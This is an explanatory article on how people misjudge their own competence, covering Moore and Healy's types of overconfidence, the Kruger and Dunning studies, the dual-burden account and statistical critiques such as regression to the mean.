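# Why people overrate their competence in unfamiliar domains, and whether the Dunning–Kruger account applies to judging AI output

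## What it means to overrate one's own ability

Self-assessment is a person's estimate of their own ability, or of how well they did on a particular task. Psychologists have compared such estimates with test results for more than a century, and the match is usually loose. People who are new to a skill have had little chance to find out how good they are. The best-known finding about poor performers is from 1999, when the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger of Cornell University reported that the students who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour overestimated themselves the most. They argued that these students lacked the skill needed both to do well and to notice their mistakes. Psychologists still dispute that explanation, and the dispute bears on some skills that almost everyone is new to, such as recognising AI-written text or judging an answer that an AI helped to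 produce.

"Overrating oneself" can refer to several different errors, and a person can make one of them without making the others.

### Three senses of overconfidence

A student, Ana, gets 10 questions right on a 20-question logic quiz. Before she sees her mark, she guesses that she got 14. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), call this overestimation, because she believes she got 4 more questions right than she did.

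Overplacement is the belief that one ranks higher than one does. Ana thinks a typical classmate got 12, so she puts herself 2 ahead. In fact the typical classmate got 13 and she is 3 behind. Moore and Healy measure overplacement by subtracting a person's real lead from the lead they believe they have, which for Ana gives 2 − (−3) = 5. Subtracting the real lead matters because people who think they are better than others are sometimes right. A student in this class who scores 18 and correctly believes she is 5 ahead of the typical classmate does not overplace herself.

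People can also be too certain of their judgments, which Moore and Healy call overprecision. Ana might say she is 90% sure that her score lies between 13 and 15. One miss proves little, but if someone gives a hundred such ranges, about ninety should contain the true value. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that the real figure can be as low as fifty. People can also be too sure of a single answer, as when Ana says she is certain of five answers and two of them are wrong. Someone can be far too certain and still underestimate herself, as Ana would if she were 90% sure that she had scored between 4 and 6.

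Researchers had often treated these errors as a single trait, "overconfidence". By Moore and Healy's count, about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. To see how the three relate, Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question trivia quizzes that ranged from easy to very hard. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned money for accuracy.

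| Quiz difficulty | Average score (of 10) | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, the students overestimated their scores but placed themselves too low relative to other people. On the easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Overestimation and overplacement were negatively correlated across the 18 quizzes (−.64). Within any one quiz they had a weak positive correlation (.29), because a low score pushes both measures up.

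New skills are often hard, and people often think they are worse than others at hard things. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people rated themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle, and one in which students gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Beginning drivers think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers think they are better. Novices therefore don't generally feel superior to everybody, but even those who feel inferior to most people can overrate themselves, because they may be worse than they think.

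Excessive certainty, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. The students were about 90% confident in ranges that contained the true score 73% of the time. They did have some sense of their own uncertainty, since those whose estimates were less accurate tended to give wider ranges (a correlation of .54 for estimates of their own scores).

It is less clear whether some people are consistently overconfident across different tasks. Li (2024) compared people's results in forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable from one task to another. Other researchers report a lasting personal tendency behind all three forms of overconfidence.

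### The total and the single answer

Researchers commonly ask people how they did in one of two ways. They can ask for an overall estimate at the end of the quiz, and Ana might say "I got 14 right". Or they can ask after each question how likely her answer is to be correct. If her replies average 70%, they imply a score of 14 out of 20, so in principle the two methods should agree. But Moore and Healy report that earlier studies found more overconfidence when people gave a probability for each answer than when they estimated how many they had right.

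One possible reason is that asking people how confident they are in each answer mixes overestimation with overprecision. Moore and Healy give the example of a question on whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure of having picked the right option overestimates their performance on that question and is also overprecise about it, and no analysis of the reply can separate the two errors. Roughly 74% of the studies of overestimation relied on this method. Researchers can measure each error separately by asking people to estimate their total score and give a range around it.

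However, confidence per answer shows whether people know which of their answers are wrong, which a total cannot show. Two more students, Ben and Carla, answer the same ten questions and get the same six right. After each answer, they state how confident they are that it is correct.

| Answer | Result | Ben's confidence | Carla's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 100% |
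| 3 | wrong | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 80% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 100% |
| 7 | right | 60% | 100% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 80% |
| 9 | right | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 80% |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Ben is perfectly calibrated because he states 60% confidence and gets 60% of his answers right. Carla's average confidence is 92%, which is 32 points higher than the share she gets right.

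Error detection is the ability to tell which of one's own answers are right and which are wrong, and on this measure the two students' ranking reverses. In all 24 possible pairings of one of Carla's right answers with one of her wrong ones, she was more confident in the right one. Ben's confidence ratings don't distinguish his right answers from his wrong ones, so anyone using them to pick the right answer from such a pair would do no better than chance.

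The two faults call for different remedies. Carla sounds overconfident, but she could improve her paper by rechecking every answer she felt less than certain about. Someone who knew her habits could also correct her figures by reading her "80%" as "probably wrong". No such rule would help Ben, because his confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. If each of them adds up their confidence to predict a total score, Ben correctly predicts 6, while Carla predicts 9.2, which is too high. The accuracy of a person's overall estimate is therefore poor evidence of whether they can find their own mistakes.

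### How well people judge their abilities in general

Most large reviews instead measure the correlation between how people rate their ability and how they perform. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they rise perfectly in step. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, each of which had pooled many studies, and found an average correlation of .29. The data came from more than 330,000 people, according to Iowa State University (2014).

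A correlation of that size means that, if self-ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, the better performer of two people picked at random will give the higher self-rating about 59% of the time. With no self-knowledge, the figure would be 50%. People therefore know something about their abilities, but someone choosing between two candidates by their self-ratings alone would pick the worse one about 41% of the time.

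Later work has produced a similar figure. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), a meta-analysis of 115 samples and 36,833 people, reports a correlation of .30 between self-assessed and measured intelligence.

The average hides large differences between skills. In Zell and Krizan's data, the correlation ranged from .09 for nonverbal skills, such as reading other people's expressions, to .63 for competence in a language. The language figure came from a single meta-analysis of about 2,500 people and may be too high. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, with more than 68,500 participants, reports a correlation of .466, which is still well above the general average. Zell and Krizan suggest that language learners constantly find out whether they were understood, whereas people seldom learn whether they read a face correctly.

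Self-ratings also correlated more strongly with performance when people rated a specific skill (.28) rather than a broad one (.18). Familiarity made only a small difference, with a correlation of .32 for familiar tasks and .26 for unfamiliar ones. Only two of the 22 meta-analyses allowed that comparison, so it is weak evidence that people judge themselves especially poorly in unfamiliar domains. Surprisingly, self-ratings tracked performance about as well after people took the test (.29) as before (.27).

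Some of the shortfall comes from unreliable tests, whose scores will differ from even an accurate self-assessment. In ten meta-analyses that reported both corrected and uncorrected figures, correcting for measurement error raised the average correlation modestly, from .27 to .35.

Zell and Krizan point out that none of these numbers shows that people *over*rate themselves. If every student in Ana's class guessed exactly 4 marks too high, the correlation between guesses and marks would be 1, even though they all overestimated. In another class, the guesses might be right on average but unrelated to who did well.

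### The Dunning–Kruger pattern and the dual-burden account

Unlike a correlation, the Dunning–Kruger pattern describes the direction and size of the error. Low scorers overestimate themselves much more than high scorers do. To look for the pattern, researchers usually sort people into four equal groups by score and compare each group's average self-rating with its average result. They often express both as percentiles, the share of other people a person outscored. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis, puts the bottom quarter's overestimation at 37 percentile points and the top quarter's underestimation at 20. As an observation, the pattern is among the most solid findings in this field.

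Kruger and Dunning explain this pattern with the dual-burden account. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) writes that people who know little about a subject lack the knowledge that would show them how little they know, so they rate themselves too highly. Experts, in his view, overestimate their peers' knowledge and so place themselves too low. Dunning presents this explanation as a description of the effect itself, as many writers do. This causes much confusion, because one writer can call "the Dunning–Kruger effect" well established and mean the pattern, while another calls it refuted and means the explanation.

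The pattern and the dual-burden account are separable. The pattern concerns people's average estimates of their total score or rank, whereas under the account, people with little skill are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If the weak students in a class all resembled Carla, they would greatly overestimate their scores but still know which answers were shaky. Weak students like Ben would not overestimate at all, even though they would be as bad at spotting their mistakes as the account supposes.

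The pattern can arise even when nobody has any insight into their own performance. Suppose everyone who takes Ana's quiz guesses 14. Those who scored 10 overestimate their score by 4, and those who scored 17 underestimate theirs by 3. The chart would look much like the famous one, although the strong students knew no more about their performance than the weak ones did. Some researchers therefore attribute much of the pattern to regression to the mean rather than to differences in insight. Regression to the mean is the tendency of people who are extreme on one measure to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly related to it. Other researchers point to the reasonable beliefs about themselves that people bring to a test.

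According to Scientific American's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Isn’t What You Think It Is*, students in the 1999 research took a 20-question logic test. The bottom quarter averaged 10 right answers and the top quarter 17, but both groups guessed they had got about 14 right. When the students ranked themselves against the others, the bottom quarter claimed on average to have beaten 62% of them and the top quarter 68%.

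Those figures also contradict the popular misreading that the least able people are the most confident. The weakest students ranked themselves a little below the strongest, and the two groups gave similar estimates of their raw scores. Similarly, when Clearer Thinking asked people to estimate their intelligence, the worst-performing quarter put itself at the 63rd percentile and the best at the 70th. In the pooled figures, the bottom quarter overestimated its percentile by 37 points and the top quarter underestimated its own by 20. Because those quarters sit on average at about the 12th and 88th percentiles, these errors imply self-ratings near the 50th and the 68th. Dunning told Discover Magazine that the low scorers "weren't as confident as the top performers".

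The misreading probably survives because it makes a good insult. Scientific American's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Shows that People Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* describes how the hypothesis became a taunt in online arguments, and adds that everyone has gaps in their expertise. Low scorers stand out less for the scores they claim than for how far those claims are from their actual scores. Ana's guess of 14 was no higher than the best students' guess in 1999, but it was 4 too high because she had only 10 answers right.

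## The view that unskilled people cannot see their own mistakes

A person needs to know the rules of grammar both to write a correct sentence and to check one. Someone who thinks "between you and I" is correct English will write it and find nothing wrong with it on rereading. Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that many intellectual and social skills work this way. On their dual-burden account, people who lack one of these skills therefore make more mistakes than others and can't recognise the mistakes they make.

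Missing one's mistakes doesn't by itself produce a high opinion of one's work, as the example of Ben showed. Kruger and Dunning therefore add that people pick the answer that looks best to them on each question. A student who can't see that an answer is wrong still thinks it was the most reasonable one available, and after twenty such answers she concludes that the test went fairly well. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, gives the example of children who work out 33 − 17 as 24. They get this by following a rule, subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and if they check their answer by the same rule, they will get 24 again.

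By "incompetent", Kruger and Dunning mean less competent than one's peers at a particular thing, so the account applies to everybody at something. They drew four predictions from it:

- Low scorers should overestimate themselves far more than high scorers do.
- They should be worse at recognising good and bad answers, including other people's.
- Seeing better answers from other people shouldn't make them more realistic.
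- They should become more realistic once someone teaches them the skill, although by then they will no longer be unskilled.

### Jokes, logic and grammar

Kruger and Dunning tested these predictions in four studies, all with Cornell undergraduates. In Study 1, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were on a scale from 1 to 11. Eight professional comedians had rated the same jokes. Kruger and Dunning dropped one comedian whose ratings didn't match the others', then scored each student by how closely the student's ratings agreed with those of the remaining seven. The students also ranked their ability to recognise what is funny compared with the average Cornell student. On average they put themselves at the 66th percentile, although the true average has to be the 50th. The 16 students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th.

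Mistakes are hard to identify in judgments of humour, because someone who disagrees with seven comedians may simply have unusual taste. Kruger and Dunning acknowledged this and then used questions with definite answers. In Study 2, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a preparation guide for law school admissions. In Study 3, 84 students read 20 sentences, each with a part underlined, and decided whether that part was correct or should be replaced with one of four rewordings.

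| Test | Group | Actual percentile | Claimed percentile | Actual score (of 20) | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Bottom quarter | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| Logic | Top quarter | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar | Bottom quarter | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| Grammar | Top quarter | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |

The estimated scores matter because a claimed rank depends on guesses about both one's own score and everyone else's. A low scorer who puts herself at the 62nd percentile might know how she did but think that her classmates did worse. But the low scorers also overestimated the number of questions they had got right, by nearly half in logic and by 40% in grammar. The logic class as a whole overestimated only slightly, with an average estimate of 13.3 and an average score of 12.9.

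Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited the bottom and top quarters back, and all 36 students came. Each student received five classmates' completed tests and estimated how many answers each classmate had got right. The bottom quarter's estimates correlated .37 with the true scores, against .66 for the top quarter, and were off by a total of 17.4 marks over the five tests, against 9.2. Vanity about their own work would not explain why the low scorers were worse at grading other people's. This is some of the most direct evidence in the 1999 paper that answering questions correctly and judging answers depend on the same skill, though it comes from small groups, and the .37 correlation shows that the low scorers could still tell better tests from worse ones to some extent.

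The students then looked at their own tests again and re-rated themselves. The low scorers had just seen a representative sample of their classmates' work, much of it better than theirs, but their estimates showed no reliable change. Their average estimate of their rank on the test went from the 61st percentile to the 65th.

### A ten-minute logic lesson

Study 4 tested the prediction that teaching people a skill would show them how badly they had done. Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic problems called Wason selection tasks. Each problem showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and stated a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other." The students had to say which cards they would need to turn over to test the rule. The answer here is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. People who consistently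 get such problems wrong usually turn over only A, or A and 7, the two cards mentioned in the rule.

The 37 students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 problems on average and believed they had solved 5.5. A randomly chosen half of all the participants then spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to solve this kind of problem, while the other half did an unrelated task. Afterwards, everyone marked each of their own earlier answers as right or wrong and rated themselves again.

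| Bottom quarter | Self-rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesson (19 students) | Percentile for logical ability | 55 | 44 |
| | Percentile on this test | 51 | 32 |
| | Problems solved (of 10) | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Without the lesson (18 students) | Percentile for logical ability | 55 | no reliable change |
| | Percentile on this test | 55 | no reliable change |
| | Problems solved (of 10) | 5.8 | 6.3 |

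The lesson improved these students' logic and lowered their opinion of their own logical ability. They still overestimated their rank, placing themselves at the 32nd percentile when they were at about the 13th, but they no longer reliably overestimated how many problems they had solved. Because their test scores were fixed before the lesson began, Kruger and Dunning saw the result as their best answer to critics who would call the whole pattern a statistical by-product.

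Kruger and Dunning thought the lesson had corrected students' self-ratings by teaching them to spot errors. They tested this with a mediation analysis, a set of regressions that checks whether one thing affects another by way of a third. Their measure of error-spotting was how accurately students marked their own answers. Among the 70 students who had no lesson, low scorers marked their own tests much less accurately (a standardised coefficient of .75). Those who marked badly also had more inflated self-ratings, even with test scores held constant (.40 to .50). In the bottom quarter, the lesson no longer predicted how much students overrated themselves once the analysis controlled for marking accuracy.

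This analysis is weaker than it looks because the marking score and the overestimate are partly the same number. Suppose a student gets all ten problems wrong but believes that six are right. She will mark those six wrong answers as right, which both lowers her marking score to 4 out of 10 and makes her overestimate her total by 6. The low scorers without the lesson were close to this case, since they had almost nothing right, thought they had solved 6.3 problems, and marked 3.5 answers correctly. Those who had the lesson marked 9.3 correctly. Because the bottom quarter had so few right answers, the exercise can't show how well these students could detect errors.

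The experiment is sounder than the mediation analysis because participants were randomly assigned to get the lesson. But the lesson also worked somewhat like an answer key. Anyone who learns the correct method can see that an earlier answer doesn't fit it, and the top quarter, all of whom had perfect scores, raised their estimates after the lesson confirmed their method. Study 4 therefore gives good evidence that low scorers had sincerely failed to see their errors and could see them once they knew the rule. It gives less evidence that they were worse at noticing errors than a strong student would be after getting a problem wrong.

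Dunning describes a later analysis of the same 140 students that bears on why they had not noticed their errors. Thirty-six of them each used a single method for every problem. Twenty-eight used a correct method and scored 10, while the other eight used a wrong one and scored 0. On average, the first group thought they had solved 8.9 problems and the second group 8.3. Across the whole sample, students' confidence was more closely related to how consistently they applied a rule than to how many answers they got right. Eight people are very few, but their results fit the argument well, because they were almost as confident using a wrong rule as the other 28 were using a right one.

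### A course exam, and money at stake

Laboratory tests may catch people unprepared, so Dunning also reports a study of 141 students who had just taken a college exam. They estimated their score out of 45, their rank on the exam and their rank in mastery of the course material. On average, they placed themselves at about the 70th percentile for mastery and the 68th for the exam, and estimated a score of 37 when the true average was 34. Students in the bottom quarter were at the 12th percentile but placed themselves near the 60th, and they overestimated their scores by nearly 30%.

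These students did have some idea of how they had done. Their estimated and actual scores correlated .60, whereas in Study 2 no self-rating correlated more than .19 with performance on the logic test. The bottom quarter rated themselves 15 to 20 percentile points lower than the top quarter rated themselves. An accurate rating would have been much lower, but "unaware" is too strong a word for people who sense that they did worse than others and misjudge by how much.

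Similar gaps appear outside the classroom. At a college debating tournament, teams in the bottom quarter thought they were winning nearly 60% of their matches but won 22%. *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2026) reports that Dunning told the Academy in October 2025 that researchers have found the same thing in groups including poker players, surgical trainees, aviation students and wine tasters.

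Low scorers seem to believe their inflated estimates, rather than knowing the truth and preferring not to admit it. Dunning and his colleagues offered some students $30 if they estimated their score on a logic quiz to within 5%, and $100 if they got it exactly right. The money made the estimates no more accurate, and nobody won the $100. In another study that Dunning cites, the economist Paul Ferraro let students use exam points to buy insurance before a final exam. One policy took 10 points and returned 20 if the student finished in the bottom half of the class. The other took 4 points and returned 8 if the student finished between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Twice as many students stood to gain from the first policy, but twice as many bought the second, and over 80% of those who bought the second finished in the bottom half. Some may have been unwilling to give up 10 points for the first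 policy, but they still risked points on finishing above average, which suggests that they expected to.

### Why high scorers underrate their rank

The best students underrated their rank. The dual-burden account can't explain this error because these students had the skill, so Kruger and Dunning turned to the false-consensus effect, the tendency to assume that other people respond as you do. A student who finds the questions easy assumes that her classmates do too. She may correctly believe that she got 16 out of 20 and still underrate her rank because she thinks a typical classmate got 15.

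The grammar results support this explanation. Students in the top quarter estimated their scores almost exactly but ranked themselves 19 percentile points too low. After grading five classmates' papers, they raised their claimed rank from the 70th percentile to the 80th but did not change their estimated scores, as expected if they had been wrong only about other people. The logic results support the explanation less well, because the top quarter underestimated its score by almost 3 marks. However, that group had only 13 students, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

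Dunning and his colleagues later pooled several studies and tried to measure how much people's errors in ranking themselves came from misjudging their own score and how much from misjudging the average person's score. They estimated how much weight people gave to each score when they ranked themselves, then recalculated the ranks as if people had known one of the two true scores.

| Error in claimed rank (percentile points) | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
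|---|---|---|
| As people actually ranked themselves | 45 too high | 14 too low |
| If they had known their own score | 15 too high | 9 too low |
| If they had known the average score | 50 too high | 8 too low |

Low scorers overestimated their own performance. They also overestimated other people's, which lowered their claimed ranks a little, so correcting only their belief about others would have made those ranks less accurate. For high scorers, correcting either belief improves accuracy by about the same amount. Dunning writes that top performers judge themselves correctly and other people incorrectly, but by his own figures they misjudged both about equally.

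Neither explanation accounts for everyone who overrated themselves. Kruger and Dunning noted that students outside the bottom quarter also did so, by just over 6 percentile points on average, and said their analysis could not explain this.

### Skills for which judging and doing differ

The argument holds only if doing a task and judging it draw on the same knowledge. The 1999 tests met that condition almost by design, since picking the correct wording from a list and rating a joke are both acts of judgment. No student had to write a sentence or make anyone laugh. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well people assess work they have produced.

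Kruger and Dunning expected the account to fail for skills that people can judge without being able to perform. A basketball coach may understand the game thoroughly but be unable to dunk, and an art appraiser can recognise fine calligraphy without the steady hand to produce it. A golfer doesn't need a good swing to notice that the ball has gone into the trees. Kruger and Dunning also thought that people need some minimum of knowledge before they can overrate themselves. Hardly anyone believes they can translate Slovenian proverbs, for example, because no answer comes to mind.

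For some intellectual skills, the overlap between judging and doing is less clear than it is for grammar. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on self-assessment, doing one's work and checking it take the same or similar knowledge in most domains. Its example is a class of students factoring quadratic equations. But a student who can't find the factors of x² + 5x + 6 can still check a proposed answer, (x + 2)(x + 3), by multiplying out the brackets, which is an easier skill. Whether judging and doing overlap depends on what means of checking a person has.

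Dunning offers a rough test of the idea. If people misjudge themselves because judging a task takes the same skill as doing it, their self-ratings should be more accurate where the two take different skills. An older review he cites found correlations between self-rated and actual performance of about .47 for athletic tasks, .28 for job interviews, .17 for interpersonal ability and .04 for managerial skill. In another study, college football players agreed with their coaches about their strength, speed and size, which anyone can measure, but rated themselves higher than the coaches did on mental toughness and "football sense".

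However, athletes also get far more feedback than managers do. A sprinter sees the clock after every race, whereas a manager may never learn whether a different decision would have turned out better. The results for language make it even harder to attribute poor self-assessment only to people needing the same skill to perform a task and to judge their performance. Self-ratings and measured ability correlated at .63 for language competence, the highest of any skill in Zell and Krizan's data. If needing the same skill were enough to prevent accurate self-assessment, language learners should be among the worst at judging themselves, since grammar is the model case for the dual-burden account.

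Judging and doing are easier to separate in singing, because a singer produces a note with the voice and checks it by ear. *Acquired and congenital disorders of sung performance*, a review, describes an experiment in which 79 people imitated short melodies. Ten sang at least a semitone too high or too low, but they could tell pitches apart as well as the good singers could. Other studies have found that people who hear pitch better also sing better, and *The Linked Dual Representation model of vocal perception and production* calls the evidence mixed. The same paper describes an experiment in which training made people better at hearing small differences in pitch but no better at singing them. These results suggest that many poor singers hear pitch well enough to notice their own wrong notes, though telling two recorded tones apart isn't quite the same as noticing a mistake while singing.

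People's opinions of their singing also look different from those of their logic. *Uncovering phenotypes of poor-pitch singing* (Berkowska and Dalla Bella, 2013) cites a survey of more than 1,000 university students, about 60% of whom said they could not imitate a melody accurately. In laboratory tests, 85 to 90% of people without training can sing in tune, though stricter criteria give lower figures, so the common error is to underrate oneself. In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Singing Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Stead and colleagues (2026) had 996 Australian twins sing single notes, "Happy Birthday" and some unfamiliar tunes while software measured their pitch. Self-rated and measured ability correlated at .66, more than twice the average that Zell and Krizan found across abilities. Earlier singing studies had reported correlations between .18 and .49. Yeom and colleagues suspect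 theirs was higher because their tasks resembled everyday singing, in which people have had years to find out how they sound.

All this fits the view that self-assessment is harder when it takes the same skill as the task itself, but the Dunning–Kruger pattern also appears where that view wouldn't predict it. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which people pointed at a dot or remembered where it had been. Neither task requires anything like a knowledge of grammar, yet the least skilled people still overestimated themselves the most.

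### Dunning's view in 2026

Dunning still defends the account, within much the same limits. In an interview in Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), he said the effect is most worrying when performance and judgment overlap heavily. In logic, he said, "they're practically the same thing, but not in sports". He knows he is a horrible golfer because he can see where the ball lands. He also warned of the danger of never having met a better example. He thought he was a fairly good cellist until he heard a recording by Jacqueline du Pré. He had always been able to hear his own playing, but he hadn't known how good a cello could sound.

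Dunning also responded to a study, which he didn't name, that measured the ability to judge a performance separately from the ability to produce one. It found that high performers were no better at judging. His description matches the main experiment by McIntosh and colleagues, in which 151 people solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence after each answer. Weak performers' ratings distinguished less well between their right and wrong answers, but the difference was about what their limited knowledge of the puzzles would predict. They used what they knew as well as strong performers did. Dunning told Nautilus that this result supports his view. He argued that expertise helps with both performing and judging, and that nobody separates the two in real life.

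That reply is a fair defence of the shared-skill premise, since Kruger and Dunning's account never required low scorers to have a defect beyond ignorance. But it does not defend the rest of the account, because McIntosh and colleagues also found that the differences in judging did not cause the overestimation.

Dunning said in the interview that his recent research found experts better than novices at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones, but even more confident than novices that they are right when they are wrong. This is consistent with the 1999 reasoning, since a wrong answer looks like the best one available to whoever chooses it, and an expert has more reasons for thinking so. But it means that skilled people can also be confident in their mistakes and fail to see them.

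## The view that the pattern is mostly a statistical by-product

Something like the Dunning–Kruger pattern also appears in data unrelated to self-knowledge. In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) give the example of ranking 100 people by height and then by weight. On average, the 25 shortest people will rank higher for weight than for height, and the 25 tallest will rank lower. The imperfect correlation between height and weight is enough to explain this, since the 25 shortest people are not all among the 25 lightest.

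Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, applied this reasoning to Kruger and Dunning's results. (Krueger and Kruger are different people.) They argued that regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect are together enough to produce the famous chart. Regression occurs because self-ratings follow performance only loosely, and the better-than-average effect is the tendency of most people to rate themselves above their group's average. If they are right, low scorers could overestimate themselves the most without being any worse at judging themselves than high scorers.

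### Drawing the chart from two assumptions

The argument is easiest to check in standard deviations, which measure how widely a group's results are spread. If test scores follow a bell curve, the bottom quarter averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean and the top quarter 1.27 above it. Suppose self-ratings have the same spread and correlate 0.3 with scores, which is close to the average Zell and Krizan found across many abilities. Someone who scores one standard deviation below the mean will, on average, rate herself only 0.3 below it. The bottom quarter's self-ratings will average 0.3 × −1.27 = −0.38, and the top quarter's +0.38. The bottom quarter therefore overrates itself by an average of 0.89 standard deviations, and the top quarter underrates itself by the same amount.

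In the 1999 study, low scorers misjudged themselves by much more than high scorers did. Krueger and Mueller's second assumption, that everyone's self-rating is 0.4 standard deviations too high, produces this asymmetry because it increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top.

| Quarter | Average score | Self-rating, no bias | Error | Self-rating, bias of 0.4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
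| Bottom | −1.27 | −0.38 | +0.89 | +0.02 | +1.29 |
| Second | −0.32 | −0.10 | +0.23 | +0.30 | +0.63 |
| Third | +0.32 | +0.10 | −0.23 | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| Top | +1.27 | +0.38 | −0.89 | +0.78 | −0.49 |

In this calculation, low scorers are no worse at judging themselves than anyone else. Their self-ratings contain the same amount of information, random error and upward bias. The calculation also accounts for a result that Kruger and Dunning said they could not explain: students outside the bottom quarter overrated themselves too. With these figures, people at every level below about the 72nd percentile overrate themselves on average.

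Krueger and Mueller ran a study like the 1999 one and found what this model predicts. The errors were no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either the regression or the better-than-average effect. They also tested several variables that might link low skill to inflated self-ratings, a link that Kruger and Dunning's theory requires, but none did. When ranking themselves, high scorers more often ignored their own estimates of how other people had done, which made them the worse judges in that respect.

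In the same year, Ackerman, Beier and Bowen made the point with simulated data. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, a blog post on the dispute, describes how they generated 500 pairs of random numbers that correlated at .19, the highest correlation in Kruger and Dunning's logic study. The bottom quarter had a simulated score of −1.22 and a simulated self-rating of −0.21, while the top quarter had a score of 1.36 and a self-rating of 0.27.

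The pattern can appear even when self-ratings correlate strongly with scores. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, note that it depends on how much self-ratings rise for each extra mark, which is determined by the spread of the self-ratings as well as by the correlation. Suppose Ana's classmates score between 8 and 18 and guess between 12 and 16, with the guesses rising linearly with the scores. The correlation is 1, yet the weakest student overestimates by 4 marks and the strongest underestimates by 2.

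### How an unreliable test adds to the pattern

Test scores partly reflect luck, such as which topics come up and which guesses turn out right, so students who score in the bottom quarter tend to be unlucky as well as less skilled. If two versions of a test correlate at 0.5, a group that averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean on the first will average about 0.64 below it on the second. Suppose the group's members judge their ability accurately and rate themselves, on average, 0.64 standard deviations below the mean. A researcher who compares those ratings with the first test will wrongly conclude that they overestimate themselves by more than 0.6 standard deviations.

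McIntosh and Della Sala call it "double dipping" when researchers use the same score both to sort people into groups and to measure how wrong their self-ratings are. The problem is worst when everyone tested scores near chance, because luck then largely determines who comes last.

*The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* objects that a test's unreliability hardly matters when people who have just taken it estimate their score. Even if the test measures ability poorly, a student's score is the number of questions she got right. This is true, but luck can still distort her estimate, because if she guessed at five answers, she can't know how many were correct.

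### Hard tests and the best performers

If the better-than-average effect tilts the chart, a test that makes everyone feel below average should tilt it the other way. Changing the bias in the table from +0.4 to −0.4 swaps the two groups' errors, making the bottom quarter wrong by 0.49 and the top quarter by 1.29.

Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested this in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* (2006) by giving people trivia quizzes and word games that seemed either easy or difficult. In one study, they made a quiz harder by requiring very precise answers. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) summarises the results. After an easy task, people at every skill level thought they had done well compared with others, so the best performers were roughly right and the worst were far too confident. After a difficult task, people at every level thought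 they had done badly, so the worst performers judged their rank quite accurately and the best greatly underrated theirs. People's estimates depended much more on how hard the task seemed than on how well they had done.

McIntosh and Della Sala argue that the dual-burden account cannot explain this reversal and that regression easily can. This seems right for rank, because a theory in which skill brings insight doesn't predict that the most skilled people will misjudge their rank the most. But ranking oneself also requires knowing how other people did, and the reversal doesn't show that weak performers knew their own scores. On Moore and Healy's hardest quizzes, students ranked themselves too low but still overestimated their scores.

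Ehrlinger and colleagues, a team that included Dunning and Kruger, replied that the 1999 tests were hard too. The average student got between 49% and 66% of the questions right, and low scorers still overrated their rank. This reply does not address how hard a test *seems*. In 1999, the bottom quarter solved almost none of the card problems but thought they had solved more than half. Their better objection was that trivia and word games are unfamiliar, so people had little idea how well they or anyone else would do.

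### Two attempts to do without psychology

Edward Nuhfer and colleagues reproduced the chart with random numbers in 2016. In 2017, they reported on more than a thousand people, from new undergraduates to professors, who rated their competence in many areas of scientific reasoning and then took a test on them. The researchers compared people by level of education instead of test score, which avoids using the score both to group people and to calculate their errors. The average error was close to zero at every level. Professors' errors varied less than undergraduates', which suggests that education made people's self-ratings more precise but no more modest.

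However, grouping people by education may miss those who are much weaker than others at their own level, because first-year students know their year and can lower their self-ratings accordingly. Dunning has also complained that Nuhfer's team collected detailed self-ratings but then sorted people into crude categories, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident.

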